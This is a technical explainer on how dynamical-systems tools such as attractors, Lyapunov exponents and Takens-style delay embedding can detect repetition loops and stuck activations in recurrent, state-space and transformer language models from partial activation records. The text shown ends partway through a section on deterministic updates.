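# Detecting stuck and looping activity in recurrent and long-context models from a partial record of their activations

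## What does it mean for a model's activations to be stuck?

A repetition loop is a stretch of generated text in which a language model repeats words, statements or digits without making progress. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The prompt was a logic puzzle in which twelve people each make a claim about who is lying, and the model must work out who tells the truth. The reasoning starts sensibly and reaches two assignments that both look consistent. The model then writes that such a puzzle should have one answer, so there must be a mistake somewhere. It writes "I'm at a loss", then proposes to try another approach and count the truth-tellers in each scenario. The count changes nothing, and the model repeats the same sentences word for word, over and over.

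Such loops waste computation as well as ruining the answer, because the model often keeps generating until it reaches its token limit. *ExpConCAD* (2026), which describes a system that turns verbal descriptions into computer-aided designs, reports that Qwen3.5-27B repeated itself until the context window was full in 8.5% of samples in one configuration and 10% in another. GPT-5 never did this when it replaced Qwen3.5-27B.

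When a model's text gets stuck, its activations, the numbers its units take on as it computes, may also have settled into a single pattern or a repeating cycle of patterns that they will not leave by themselves. The theory of dynamical systems has exact terms for this, but they are harder to apply without the complete activations, and a typical record covers only one layer, a few units, or the text alone. Researchers in physics and neuroscience have long worked on inferring a whole system's behaviour from a partial record, but the problem is fairly new for language models.

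### States, attractors and slow transients

A dynamical system is a rule that turns the present situation into the next one. For a model that carries something over from step to step, the rule is

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here t counts the steps, x(t) is the input, and h(t) is the state, meaning everything that, together with the next input, determines what the model does next. The model's trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* (Kim, Larsen and Parkes, 2023) gives about the smallest useful example, a single "leaky" unit with r(t+1) = a·r(t) + b·u(t) and a between 0 and 1. The unit adds up its inputs u, and the effect of each input fades at a rate set by a. Such a system is input-driven. It would be autonomous if it had no outside input, or if its input were constant, since the constant could be included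 in F.

Two units, call them a and b, are enough to show every behaviour that matters here. (A prime marks the value at the next step.)

A fixed point is a state that the update maps to itself. For example, the update a′ = 0.5a + 1, b′ = 0.5b has a fixed point at (2, 0), and a trajectory that starts anywhere else halves its distance to (2, 0) at every step. This fixed point is also an attractor, a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and return to after a small push. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) formally defines a set A as an attractor if it has a neighbourhood from which every trajectory's distance to A goes to zero. It also calls fixed points a type of attractor, but this is true only of stable ones. With a′ = 2a and b′ = 2b, the state (0, 0) is a fixed point, but trajectories that start near it move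 away.

A line attractor is a line of fixed points. Suppose two units with activations a and b update as a′ = 0.75a + 0.25b and b′ = 0.25a + 0.75b. Each step halves the difference between them and keeps their sum the same, so a start at (3, 1) ends at (2, 2), and every state with a = b is fixed. If a push then moves the state from (2, 2) to (3, 2), the units settle at (2.5, 2.5). Only the part of the push along the line remains.

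A limit cycle is an isolated closed orbit, and it requires a nonlinear rule. In a system that moves in steps, it can be a short list of states visited in turn. One example is a′ = tanh(2b) and b′ = −tanh(2a), where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Unit b excites a, and a inhibits b. From (0.1, 0.1) the activity grows for about seven steps and then repeatedly visits (0.96, 0.96), (0.96, −0.96), (−0.96, −0.96) and (−0.96, 0.96), in that order. This cycle attracts nearby states. It helps to use "loop" for repeating text and "cycle" for repeating activations.

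Without the minus sign, the second update becomes b′ = tanh(2a). If both units start positive, they settle near (0.96, 0.96), and if both start negative, they settle near (−0.96, −0.96). If their signs differ, they swap signs at every step forever. The same weights therefore produce two attracting fixed points and a cycle, and which one the network reaches depends on its starting state. The set of starting states that lead to a given attractor is called its basin.

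The last case is the slow transient, activity that lasts a long time but would eventually die away, so it is not an attractor. If the line attractor's weights drop slightly, from 0.75 to 0.745 and from 0.25 to 0.245, the sum of the two units loses 1% per step. After 20 steps 82% of the sum is left, and it takes 69 steps to fall by half, so someone who recorded only those 20 steps could easily mistake the network for a line attractor. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes another cause of slow transients, the "ghost" of a fixed point. A stable and an unstable fixed point merge and vanish as a parameter changes, but trajectories still slow down for a long time where the pair used to be.

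None of these behaviours is a fault in itself. Kim and colleagues discuss a network with two stable fixed points that works as a memory element, because the state it rests in shows which of two inputs last sent a pulse. They also describe networks that use continuous attractors, which include the line attractor, to track a position or a moving stimulus. In looped language models, according to *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics*, a stable fixed point signals that the reasoning is complete. Calling a model stuck means judging that it should have moved on, and that judgement can't be derived from the equations alone.

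### Eigenvalues and Lyapunov exponents

The standard tool for telling whether a fixed point attracts is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F. Its entry in row i and column j gives the effect of a tiny change in unit j on unit i one step later. At a fixed point the same matrix applies at every step, so a small push along one of its eigenvectors is multiplied by the corresponding eigenvalue each time. As Farid states the test, the fixed point is linearly stable if every eigenvalue lies inside the unit circle of the complex plane.

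In the fixed-point example, both eigenvalues are 0.5. The line attractor has an eigenvalue of 0.5 across the line and exactly 1 along it, and the slow transient has 0.99 in place of the 1. An eigenvalue of size λ below 1 corresponds to a decay time of −1/ln λ steps, which is about 1.4 steps for 0.5 and about 100 for 0.99. Complex eigenvalues mean rotation. At the origin, the network with the limit cycle has eigenvalues 2i and −2i, which give a quarter turn and a doubling at each step, so the activity spirals outwards from (0.1, 0.1) until tanh limits its growth.

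Each state in a k-step cycle is a fixed point of the rule applied k times, so the cycle's stability depends on the eigenvalues of the product of the Jacobians at its k states. In the four-state cycle above, each step shrinks a small push to roughly 17% of its size, so less than a thousandth of it remains after a full round.

Eigenvalues describe long-run behavior, but short-run behavior can be quite different. Let a′ = 0.5a + 10b and b′ = 0.5b. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, yet a push of 1 on unit b drives unit a to 10 after one step, keeps it at 10 after the second, and leaves it at 5 after the fourth. Linear dynamics whose modes are not at right angles to each other are called non-normal. They can produce large and lasting activity without any slow eigenvalue.

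Lyapunov exponents extend the idea to trajectories that never settle or repeat. To calculate one, we start two trajectories a tiny distance apart, take the logarithm of the factor by which the distance changes at each step, and average over a long run. A positive exponent means that nearby trajectories separate, which is the mark of chaos, and a negative one means that they converge. A system has as many exponents as dimensions, and the largest determines whether a typical small push grows or shrinks. The largest exponent is about −0.7 for the fixed point, −1.8 for the cycle, −0.01 for the slow transient and 0 for the line attractor. Farid notes that a forward pass through an ordinary transformer has between 6 and about 100 layers. This is too few for a long-run average, so we have to use exponents calculated over a finite number of layers instead.

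### What the state is in each kind of model

The state of a plain recurrent network is the vector r of all n unit activities, which is all the network carries from one step to the next. Kim and colleagues write the update as r(t+1) = f(A·r(t) + B·u(t) + d), where A contains the connection weights among the units, B contains the weights on the input u, d is a bias, and f is a squashing function. State-space models, such as Mamba, also carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. Each layer updates its own block of numbers by a linear rule, whose coefficients depend on the incoming token in newer versions. The state is all these blocks together, plus a short buffer of recent inputs in some versions. In both families, the state can in principle return exactly to an earlier value.

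Instead of such a vector, a transformer's state is a cache of keys and values, numbers that each layer computes for every token and draws on when predicting later ones. The cache grows with the text, so Farid points out that the process never returns to an earlier state, and that statements about loops and attractors in generation are really about a projection of the state onto the recent tokens. A transformer that has written a sentence forty times is in a different state from the one it was in after thirty-nine. This difference may often have no effect on what follows. But if the prompt asked for the sentence fifty times, the model can repeat it perfectly and still stop after the fiftieth, because the full state holds the count.

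A model is certain to return to an earlier context if it sees only its last n tokens and picks each new token deterministically. With a vocabulary of V tokens, it has at most V^n possible contexts, so it must eventually repeat one, and from then on it loops forever. This guarantee has no practical use when V is in the tens of thousands and n is in the thousands, because the loop might not start until long after any real run has ended.

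A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token; the name implies no fault. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a design of this type. A first group of layers reads the text and produces a representation e. A core block then updates a latent state s, which starts as random noise, by

s(i+1) = core(adapter([e, s(i)]))

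and a last group of layers turns the result into a prediction. The weights of the core are the same at every pass and e enters unchanged each time. For a given text the passes therefore form an autonomous system of fixed size, and the terms fixed point and limit cycle apply to it literally, with no talk of projections.

### Three kinds of step

Studies also differ in what they count as one time step. A step may be one token, one layer (or one pass through a shared block), or one turn of a conversation.

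*Chaos in reason* (2026) names two of these. A horizontal trajectory follows the hidden state of the newest token, at one fixed layer, from one generated token to the next. A vertical trajectory follows a single token up through the layers. In an ordinary transformer, the vertical direction is a poor place to look for attractors because each layer has its own weights, so F changes at each step. In a looped transformer, the natural step is one pass through the shared block, and F stays the same.

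When each step is a whole reply, the software around the model helps determine the dynamics. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed the outputs of gpt-4o-mini back to it for 30 steps under several update rules. When each reply replaces the previous text, the last reply is the entire state, apart from fixed instructions. When replies accumulate in a transcript, the state is the transcript, which the main setup cuts to its last 12,000 characters. The same weights therefore give different dynamical systems under the two rules. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) used repeated paraphrasing, in which a model rewords a sentence, then rewords its own rewording, and so on. The measure is one minus the average difference between a paraphrase and the one two steps earlier, and a value of 1 means that the text alternates exactly between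 two wordings.

These clocks are nested. A turn contains many tokens, and each token takes a full run through the layers. We can infer little about one clock from a finding on another. A looped transformer can reach a fixed point within every token while its text progresses normally. A model caught in a repetition loop still completes a forward pass for each token, and its activations need not be stuck from one layer to the next.

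### Writing text and reading it

In closed-loop generation, the model's output tokens become its next inputs. The input x(t) no longer comes from outside, so the model and its decoding rule together form an autonomous system. This system is deterministic under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and random under sampling.

Reading a fixed text differs from generating one because the model's outputs don't become its inputs. If the leaky unit from above has a = 0.5 and b = 1 and receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, its activity soon alternates between 4/3 and 2/3. The unit has no cycle of its own and would stop alternating as soon as the input did. Similarly, cyclic activations in a model that reads one sentence two hundred times are not evidence of an internal limit cycle.

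Feeding a model repeated text can still show how likely it is to stay in a loop when generating, because every token of its context is known in advance as long as the loop continues. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) compute this likelihood without generating any loops. They feed the model the repeated text, record the probability of the loop's next token at each position, and multiply these probabilities. They did this for eleven instruction-tuned models, with sentences and other units repeated up to 200 times. The result depends heavily on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding cannot leave the loop at a position where the loop's token is the most probable one, while sampling from the full distribution leaves some chance of escape at every step. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them until their total probability reaches a threshold. For thresholds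 above one half, it makes escape impossible at a position exactly when the probability of the loop's token alone reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the units tested allowed no escape at any position in the last ten repetitions, compared with none under full sampling.

The decoding rule is therefore part of F, and two runs with the same weights and activations can differ in whether the loop can end. The method covers only contexts on the loop, so it doesn't show how the model behaves near the loop after a disturbance moves it off.

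### What a partial record contains

Partial observation means a record of only some units, layers, projections or outputs of a model, and each form loses something different.

Suppose we record only unit a of the network with the four-state cycle. Its values repeat in the order 0.96, 0.96, −0.96, −0.96. In each cycle, 0.96 is followed once by 0.96 and once by −0.96, so unit a's current value does not determine its next one. Unit a alone is therefore not a state, although its last two values together are enough to determine the next.

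A record of one layer contains more numbers, but it can still make a changing state look settled. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sorted the activity at each layer inside a looped block into fixed points, orbits and "sliders", which drift steadily in one direction. For the same token, one layer often showed a fixed point while another showed an orbit or a slider. All these layers compute from the same latent state, so if that state had stopped changing, every layer's activity would have stopped changing too. The layer that looks settled is presumably still changing by amounts too small to detect.

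Projections are popular because they can be plotted. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) plots the latent states of a looped model along their first six principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. For many tokens, the states converge to a point. For some tokens in harder questions, they orbit, and the orbit is visible in all three plotted pairs of directions. Runs from different random starting states also take similar paths, which is stronger evidence than the picture of an orbit because it compares several trajectories. Like a spiral staircase seen from above, a path can look closed in a projection while it keeps moving in a direction that isn't plotted.

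The output text is the easiest record to collect and the least detailed. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if some 30-gram, a run of thirty consecutive items of text, occurs at least 20 times. This criterion is easy to reproduce, but it can place the start of a loop too late. In one of the paper's examples, the model repeatedly derives the same fact in different words before it begins repeating itself verbatim. The criterion can also miss a failure entirely. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) has a separate class of "endless" outputs, in which the model runs out of budget while still correcting itself, without settling into a repeated passage.

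Any of these records can show that activity repeats, but activity can repeat without an attractor, even in a network of two units. The linear network a′ = b, b′ = −a, started at (1, 1), runs through (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), returns to (1, 1), and repeats this forever. Its signs change in the same order as in the limit cycle described earlier. Raising a by 0.3 moves the activity to a larger cycle, which also repeats forever. The activity doesn't return to the original cycle, so that cycle is not an attractor. In the network with tanh, the same disturbance shrinks to less than 0.001 within three steps. Multiplying both weights of the linear network by 0.99 produces a slow transient. Over ten undisturbed steps it loses less than a tenth of its size, so in a noisy plot it would look like either of the other two.

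The literature does not always distinguish repeated activity from an attractor. Kaplanski counts a pattern as an attractor only if the process tends to return to it after small disturbances. Support for an attractor therefore has to come from actual disturbances or from a model of the dynamics that correctly predicts their outcome. Duan and colleagues infer a limit cycle from projections and cluster plots of sentence activations. They may well be right, but the plots show only undisturbed runs. For looped transformers, *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) raises the same doubt about observed orbits, which might support the computation or might be slowly decaying modes that merely delay settling.

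## How can the history of a few units stand in for the whole state?

In the network with the four-state cycle, one value of unit a did not determine the next, but two successive values did, even though the record did not include unit b. Delay embedding generalizes this by reconstructing a system's state from present and past values of a few observed quantities, sometimes just one.

Suppose we record the activity g of one unit. At each time t we stack the current value and some earlier ones, spaced τ steps apart, until we have k values:

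(g(t), g(t−τ), g(t−2τ), …, g(t−(k−1)τ))

This stack, the delay vector, is a point in a space of k dimensions. As t advances over a long record, the point traces out a shape. The method works if this shape is a one-to-one image of the attractor, meaning two different states on the attractor never share a delay vector.

*Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models for Partially Observed or Delayed Dynamical Systems* (Schlaginhaufen, Wenk and colleagues, 2021) explains why the map from states to delay vectors should be one-to-one. Each delay vector then corresponds to a single state, and in an autonomous system that state determines everything that follows, including the next recorded value. The delay vectors therefore have their own update rule, which doesn't involve the unrecorded units. A fixed point of the network is a fixed point of this rule, and a cycle of four states becomes a cycle of four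 delay vectors.

### Recovering an unrecorded unit

The line attractor from earlier has two units with the updates a′ = 0.75a + 0.25b and b′ = 0.25a + 0.75b. If we record only unit a, we can solve its update for the missing unit, which gives b(t−1) = 4a(t) − 3a(t−1). Putting this back into the two updates gives

a(t+1) = 1.5a(t) − 0.5a(t−1)

This rule involves unit a alone. Starting from (3, 1), unit a takes the values 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, as the rule predicts. The rule also has the same eigenvalues as the full network, 1 and 0.5, which are the solutions of λ² = 1.5λ − 0.5. So one unit's history is enough to show that activity persists in one direction and decays in the other.

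The method works only if unit b affects unit a. Solving for b means dividing by the connection weight, so with a weight of 0.25, an error in the latest reading becomes four times as large in the estimate of b. With a weight of 0.01 it would become a hundred times as large, and with a weight of zero the record would contain no information about b.

What we record also matters. If we record only the sum of the two units, it stays at 4 whether the network starts at (3, 1) or (1, 3), so we can't tell these two starts apart however long the history is.

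Bhat and Munch (2022), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Partially Observed Dynamical Systems*, make the same substitution for nonlinear systems. They repeatedly replace the hidden variables with their own update from one step earlier. Each round brings in one more past observation and pushes the dependence on hidden variables one step further back. After d rounds, only hidden values from d steps ago remain, and Bhat and Munch replace these with their average given the observations. The remaining error depends on how strongly those old hidden values still affect the present and how uncertain they are given the observations.

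The simplest example is a model of two interacting species, each with a quadratic update. Two past values of one species are enough to eliminate the other from the equations. The resulting rule is much more complicated than a quadratic, and it divides by an earlier population size, so errors grow when that population is small. Even when a one-to-one image of the state exists, it can be hard to learn from data. In tests with series of 50 or 100 points, a recurrent network built to imitate the repeated substitution predicted better than an ordinary feedforward network given the delay vector directly, at least when both had few hidden units. The gap widened as the number of delays grew.

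### Takens' theorem and its extension

The examples so far worked because we could do the algebra. Takens (1981), in *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence*, showed that the method works for almost any smooth system, without anyone knowing its equations. (Robinson (2005) notes that Aeyels had already given a positive answer in the same year, but that Takens' result contains more information.)

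For systems that move in steps, the theorem concerns states on a compact manifold of dimension d, a smooth surface of limited extent such as a circle (d = 1) or the surface of a doughnut (d = 2). The update must be smooth and have a smooth inverse, and the recorded quantity must be a smooth function of the state. Then, for typical choices of update and recorded quantity, 2d + 1 successive values of that quantity give an embedding of the manifold. An embedding is a one-to-one map whose derivative is also one-to-one, so it may stretch and bend the manifold but does not merge separate points or pinch it.

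Using more than twice as many delay entries as the dimension d typically keeps different states from being confused. Two states are confused only if all k entries of their delay vectors agree, which gives k equations in the pair's 2d coordinates. If k is larger than 2d, there are more equations than unknowns, and typically no pair of distinct states solves them. For example, a closed curve, which has dimension one, may cross itself when drawn in a plane, and a small nudge moves the crossing without removing it. In three dimensions, a small nudge is enough to remove the crossing.

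In this count, d is the dimension of the attractor or of the surface that contains it, so the count doesn't depend on the number of units. If a network of ten thousand units follows a closed curve, three values from one typical unit are enough in principle. A limit cycle of four separate states has dimension zero, so a single value is usually enough. Unit a in the four-state cycle is an exception because the network is so symmetrical. If we recorded a + 0.1b instead, all four states would give different readings.

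Chaotic attractors are often fractals rather than smooth surfaces. *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification* (2024) notes that the classical theorem then requires a smooth manifold around the attractor, and d is the dimension of that manifold. Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli removed this requirement in 1991 by using the attractor's box-counting dimension. If the number of balls of diameter δ needed to cover the attractor grows like 1/δ^d as δ shrinks, the box-counting dimension is d, which need not be a whole number.

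*A probabilistic Takens theorem* (Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak, 2018) states the extension exactly. It assumes that the attractor is compact, that the update is one-to-one and never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor, and that the number of values k is more than twice the attractor's (upper) box-counting dimension. If we take any recorded quantity that changes at a bounded rate with the state and add a random polynomial of degree at most 2k, the delay map is one-to-one on the attractor with probability one. This guarantee is stronger than Takens' "typical", which means that the choices that work form an open and dense set. Such a set comes arbitrarily close to every choice, but a random choice can still have a small probability of landing in it.

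The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, shows how much the conditions differ. It has three variables, with

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

and its attractor has two lobes, like the wings of a butterfly. Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, put its fractal dimension at about 2.06. A three-dimensional manifold around it would call for seven values under Takens' condition. The extension needs only five, the first whole number above 4.12. Barański and colleagues prove that k larger than the dimension itself is enough if we accept confusion in a set of states with probability zero, and this brings the number down to three. They remark that it would be interesting to know whether anyone has seen this halving in real data. Bhat and Munch offer a hint from simulated data. They recorded only x from the Lorenz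 system, ten times per unit of time, and their networks predicted best with three past values. However, this measures prediction error on short series, which is not quite the same as whether states get confused.

The Lorenz system also has a bad variable to record, z. The equation for z stays the same if x and y both change sign, so mirror-image trajectories on the two lobes produce identical records of z, and no number of delays will separate them.

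The theorem allows for exceptions, and someone observing a network can't add random polynomials to a unit to avoid them. *Delay Embedding of Periodic Orbits Using a Fixed Observation Function* (2017) and *Prevalence of Delay Embeddings with a Fixed Observation Function* (2018) address this problem by keeping the recorded quantity fixed. The proof in the 2018 paper requires 4d + 2 values, although 2d + 1 seems likely to be enough. If we have recorded several units, we can repeat the analysis with random mixtures of them as a simple precaution, since a symmetry that makes different states look the same in one unit's record is unlikely to do so in every mixture.

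### The condition on periodic orbits

Both theorems also restrict the periodic orbits. In the version of Takens' theorem that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use, the update over one delay must have only finitely many periodic points, with distinct eigenvalues at each. The weaker condition in the 1991 extension is that, for every p from 1 to k − 1, the set of states that return to themselves after p delays must have a dimension below p/2.

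At a fixed point, all k entries of the delay vector are equal, so the history adds nothing to the current value. If a state returns after p delays, the vector contains at most p different numbers, however long it is. Such states must therefore be few enough for p numbers to distinguish them.

Isolated fixed points meet the condition because they have dimension zero, but a line attractor has dimension 1, which exceeds the limit of one half for p = 1. Some units can still identify the resting state, such as unit a in the two-unit example, which has a different value at every point of the line. But if a unit's activity rises along the first half of the line and falls along the second, two different resting states can give the same constant reading for as long as the network rests there. This is a problem for studying stuck models, because once a network stops moving, further readings from the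 same unit add no information.

The theorems apply only to states on the attractor, and a record that begins after the activity has settled contains no examples of activity returning to it from outside. Delay embeddings can also fail to distinguish two integrator circuits with different mechanisms.

### A cosine, and how to choose the delay

Suppose a unit's activity follows cos(2πt/8), which repeats every eight steps. Its value is 0.707 at t = 1, when it is falling, and again at t = 7, when it is rising. From a single reading of 0.707, we can't tell which of the two phases the unit is in. The table shows what an earlier value adds.

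| Steps back | Reading, if now is t = 1 | Reading, if now is t = 7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.707 | −0.707 | 1.414 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.707 | −0.707 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 |

The value two steps back separates the phases best. Two steps are a quarter of the eight-step cycle, and a cosine shifted by a quarter cycle is a sine, so the pairs of current and earlier values lie on a circle. The value four steps back is always the current value with its sign reversed, and the value eight steps back is the current value itself, so neither adds anything. Stacking a hundred values at either delay would not help. The condition on periodic orbits excludes both delays, because with a delay of eight every state on the cycle counts as a fixed point, and with a delay of four every state returns after two delays.

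The theorem's condition for embedding a closed curve is three values, but that condition is sufficient, not necessary, and two values are enough here. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues similarly trained a neural network to predict the rate of change of a partially observed harmonic oscillator from its current and past readings. With a single delay of 2 time units, the mean squared error on the two training trajectories was 0.0090, and with ten delays of 0.3 it was 0.0046. A model that instead had to learn the starting values of the hidden variables had an error of 0.59.

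If we don't know the period, we have to choose the delay from the record. A common choice is the first delay at which the autocorrelation, the correlation between the record and a shifted copy of itself, reaches zero. For the cosine, the autocorrelation is 1 at no delay, 0.707 at one step and 0 at two, so we would choose a delay of two steps.

Autocorrelation detects only linear relationships, so another common choice is the delay at the first minimum of the mutual information, which measures how many bits one reading gives about another. If we sample the eight phases equally often, two readings share 1.5 bits at delays of one, two or three steps. They share 2.25 bits at four or eight steps, where each reading completely determines the other. Mutual information therefore rules out the useless delays of four and eight steps, but it gives no reason to prefer two steps over one.

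WordDisk's encyclopedia article *Conditions under which a chaotic system can be reconstructed by observation* gives a rule of thumb that the delay should be between a tenth and a half of the average time for one orbit. For the cosine, the upper end of this range is the delay of four that fails.

The usual way to choose the number of values, k, is to count false nearest neighbours, a test Kennel, Brown and Abarbanel introduced in 1992. We find delay vectors that are close together with k values and check whether they stay close when we add one more. For example, the phases t = 1 and t = 7 look identical with one value but are 1.414 apart when we add a second value from two steps back, so they were false neighbours. We raise k until such pairs have almost disappeared.

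### What noise changes

Noisy readings can distinguish two states only if the separation between them is larger than the noise, although any separation is enough when there is no noise. Suppose we sample the same cosine ten times as often, so that a cycle takes 80 steps. The readings for the two phases differ by only 0.11 one step back, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would often reverse their order. The difference is again 1.414 twenty steps back.

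Ostrow and colleagues point out that Takens' theorem doesn't cover noise or how to find the best delays, and that the smallest number of values that works in theory is not necessarily the best. They illustrate this with a noisy record of the Lorenz variable x. With too few delays, the reconstruction amplifies the noise and distorts the attractor, while too many fold the attractor into so many dimensions that the data become harder to model. With an intermediate number, the extra readings average out some of the noise and the reconstruction resembles the original butterfly-shaped attractor.

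The upper limit is partly due to chaos, since two states that are almost identical now may have quite different pasts or futures. A long stack includes these differences and can place the two states far apart. This problem is much milder for a limit cycle, because old values are as informative about the phase as recent ones.

### Sequence models as delay embeddings of their input

A sequence model must often infer something hidden from a history of inputs, as a delay embedding does. Ostrow and colleagues tested whether such models learn to build a delay embedding. They trained GPT-style transformers and linear recurrent units (simple state-space models), each with a single sequence layer, to predict the next value of x in the Lorenz system without seeing y or z.

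The training data came from 2,000 trajectories of 600 steps, without the first 100 steps of each. The main experiments added noise with a variance of 0.1. The sequence layers had 10, 25, 50 or 100 dimensions, with about 25 networks of each kind and size. The analysis included only networks that predicted better than repeating the last value.

Ostrow and colleagues then used three measures to score the sequence layer's output as an embedding. First, they trained decoders to read the hidden variables y and z from it. Second, they found each point's 20 nearest neighbours in the true state space and in the output, and calculated how much the two sets overlapped. Third, they measured unfolding, which is how widely the future values of x vary among points that are close together in the output, averaged over the next one to ten steps.

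The linear recurrent units scored better even before training, because their update already keeps a blend of past inputs. The transformers started much lower and gradually approached them. Networks with better embeddings also tended to predict better. The correlation was 0.76 for nonlinear decoding, 0.64 for neighbour overlap and 0.56 for linear decoding, but unfolding did not correlate with prediction. Ostrow and colleagues suspect that the feedforward layers after the sequence layer were wide enough to compensate for a poorly unfolded attractor.

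The linear recurrent units ended up predicting slightly better than the transformers, but noise raised their error by a larger percentage, possibly because they flatten the attractor too much. The participation ratio, a rough count of the directions that carry most of the variance, was 1.29 for a sample recurrent network and 2.47 for a sample transformer, against a little under 2 for the true attractor. On this task, ordinary feedforward networks did about as well as the recurrent units when given a hand-made delay embedding, a vector of 10 to 100 past values.

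Ng and Kutz (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings*, approach the same question through linear algebra. Their network has the update

h(t+1) = W·h(t) + x(t) + b

with as many inputs as units. We can rearrange this to x(t) = h(t+1) − W·h(t) − b, so two successive states give back the input that arrived between them. Over n steps, these equations form one large matrix with identity blocks along the diagonal and a copy of −W beside each. If the matrix has full row rank, the history of states preserves everything in the history of inputs. For the states to embed an outside system, the input history must already be an embedding of that system, so the result is an embedding of an embedding.

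Ng and Kutz prove full rank for a single unit with any weight, and for any W that is Hermitian (symmetric, if its entries are real) or unitary (a rotation, possibly with reflection). For other W, they prove it only when the largest singular value is at most ½(1 + σ²), where σ is the smallest singular value. This condition is unnecessary. The matrix without its last block of columns is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so it is invertible and the rank is full for every W.

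A matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, limits how much the matrix can amplify a relative error. For one unit with weight w, it is at most (1 + |w|)/|1 − |w||, however many lags we include. This limit is 3 for w = 0.5, 19 for w = 0.9 and 199 for w = 0.99. At w = 1, the bound grows with the number of lags n. It is 2(n + 1)/π, or about 64 for 100 lags. Adding lags never improves the conditioning, which is worst for weights close to 1, the same weights that give a unit a long memory.

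Ng and Kutz suggest that this explains why the eigenvalues of trained recurrent networks tend to lie inside the unit circle. The condition number alone can't explain that pattern, because it is also low for weights far above 1. They therefore also use a generalized determinant, which measures how much the matrix distorts volumes and grows exponentially with the number of lags once |w| exceeds 1. They leave open whether training favours stable embeddings.

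In both papers, a network reconstructs a hidden system outside itself. To detect whether a model is stuck, an observer must instead reconstruct the model's own state from a few of its units, which take the place of the Lorenz variable x. The papers' guarantees do not carry over to this task. Ng and Kutz recover the input by a subtraction that uses all the units at two successive steps, which an observer who sees only three units out of a thousand can't do.

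When a network embeds its input well, an observer can mistake the input's dynamics for the network's own. The leaky unit similarly alternated only because its input did. A stable linear recurrent network driven by the Lorenz variable can produce activations that trace a butterfly. A delay embedding of a few of its units might reconstruct that butterfly accurately, but the chaotic attractor would belong to the Lorenz system. Closed-loop generation has no such outside source, though random sampling and a growing context cause other difficulties.

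## Which assumptions of that reconstruction hold for a language model?

Takens' theorem applies to a system that receives no input, follows a deterministic and smooth rule, keeps the same state space, and stays on a low-dimensional attractor that the recorded quantity can resolve. A language model breaks several of these assumptions when it reads or writes text. Most of these failures have a remedy, and the most useful one is to store the tokens along with the activations.

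### No outside input

A model that reads a prompt receives a new token at every step, so its state alone does not determine its next state. We could try to repair this by counting the source of the input as part of the system:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), x(t+1) = G(x(t))

Stark (1999), in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing*, explains why Takens' theorem still doesn't apply. The theorem guarantees only that some system and recorded quantity arbitrarily close to the given ones will work. But in a typical nearby pair, the recorded quantity depends directly on the input, and the input source depends on the state. For a pendulum pushed at regular intervals, the instrument's reading of the pendulum's position would also depend on the timing of the pushes, which doesn't happen with real instruments. *Memory in Behavioral Models as Motion on a Slow Invariant Manifold* (2026)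 points out that people who model driven electronic devices appeal to Takens' theorem anyway.

Stark proves two replacement theorems for a system whose state has m dimensions and whose input comes from a source with n dimensions. If we have no record of the input, 2(m + n) + 1 successive values of a typical quantity reconstruct the state and the source together, provided the source's short periodic orbits are isolated and have distinct eigenvalues. If we know the input at every step, 2m + 1 values reconstruct the state alone, for almost every state of the source. With m = 5 and n = 50, that is 111 values without the inputs and 11 with them. The source of a text is whoever wrote it, and we don't know of a small n that describes a writer, so in practice we need the tokens.

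The two-unit line attractor shows what happens without them. If unit b also receives an input u, the rule for unit a becomes

a(t+1) = 1.5a(t) − 0.5a(t−1) + 0.25u(t−1)

The reconstruction works as before if we record the inputs u. Otherwise, any sequence of readings from unit a is consistent with this rule, because some inputs would have produced it.

Periodic input is easier to handle. If a recurrent network reads the same sentence repeatedly and we record its state only at the same word in each repetition, the input is the same at every observation, and Takens' theorem applies to the map from one repetition to the next. For the leaky unit with inputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, recording every second step gives r(t+2) = 0.25r(t) + 0.5. This map has a single stable fixed point at 2/3, so the unit's alternation came from the input.

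In closed-loop generation, the outside input ends with the prompt, unless a user or a tool adds text later. This is true of recurrent networks, state-space models and transformers.

### Deterministic updates

Greedy decoding is deterministic, apart from small rounding differences between runs on parallel hardware. Under sampling, each token also depends on a random draw, and the draws take the place of the outside input.

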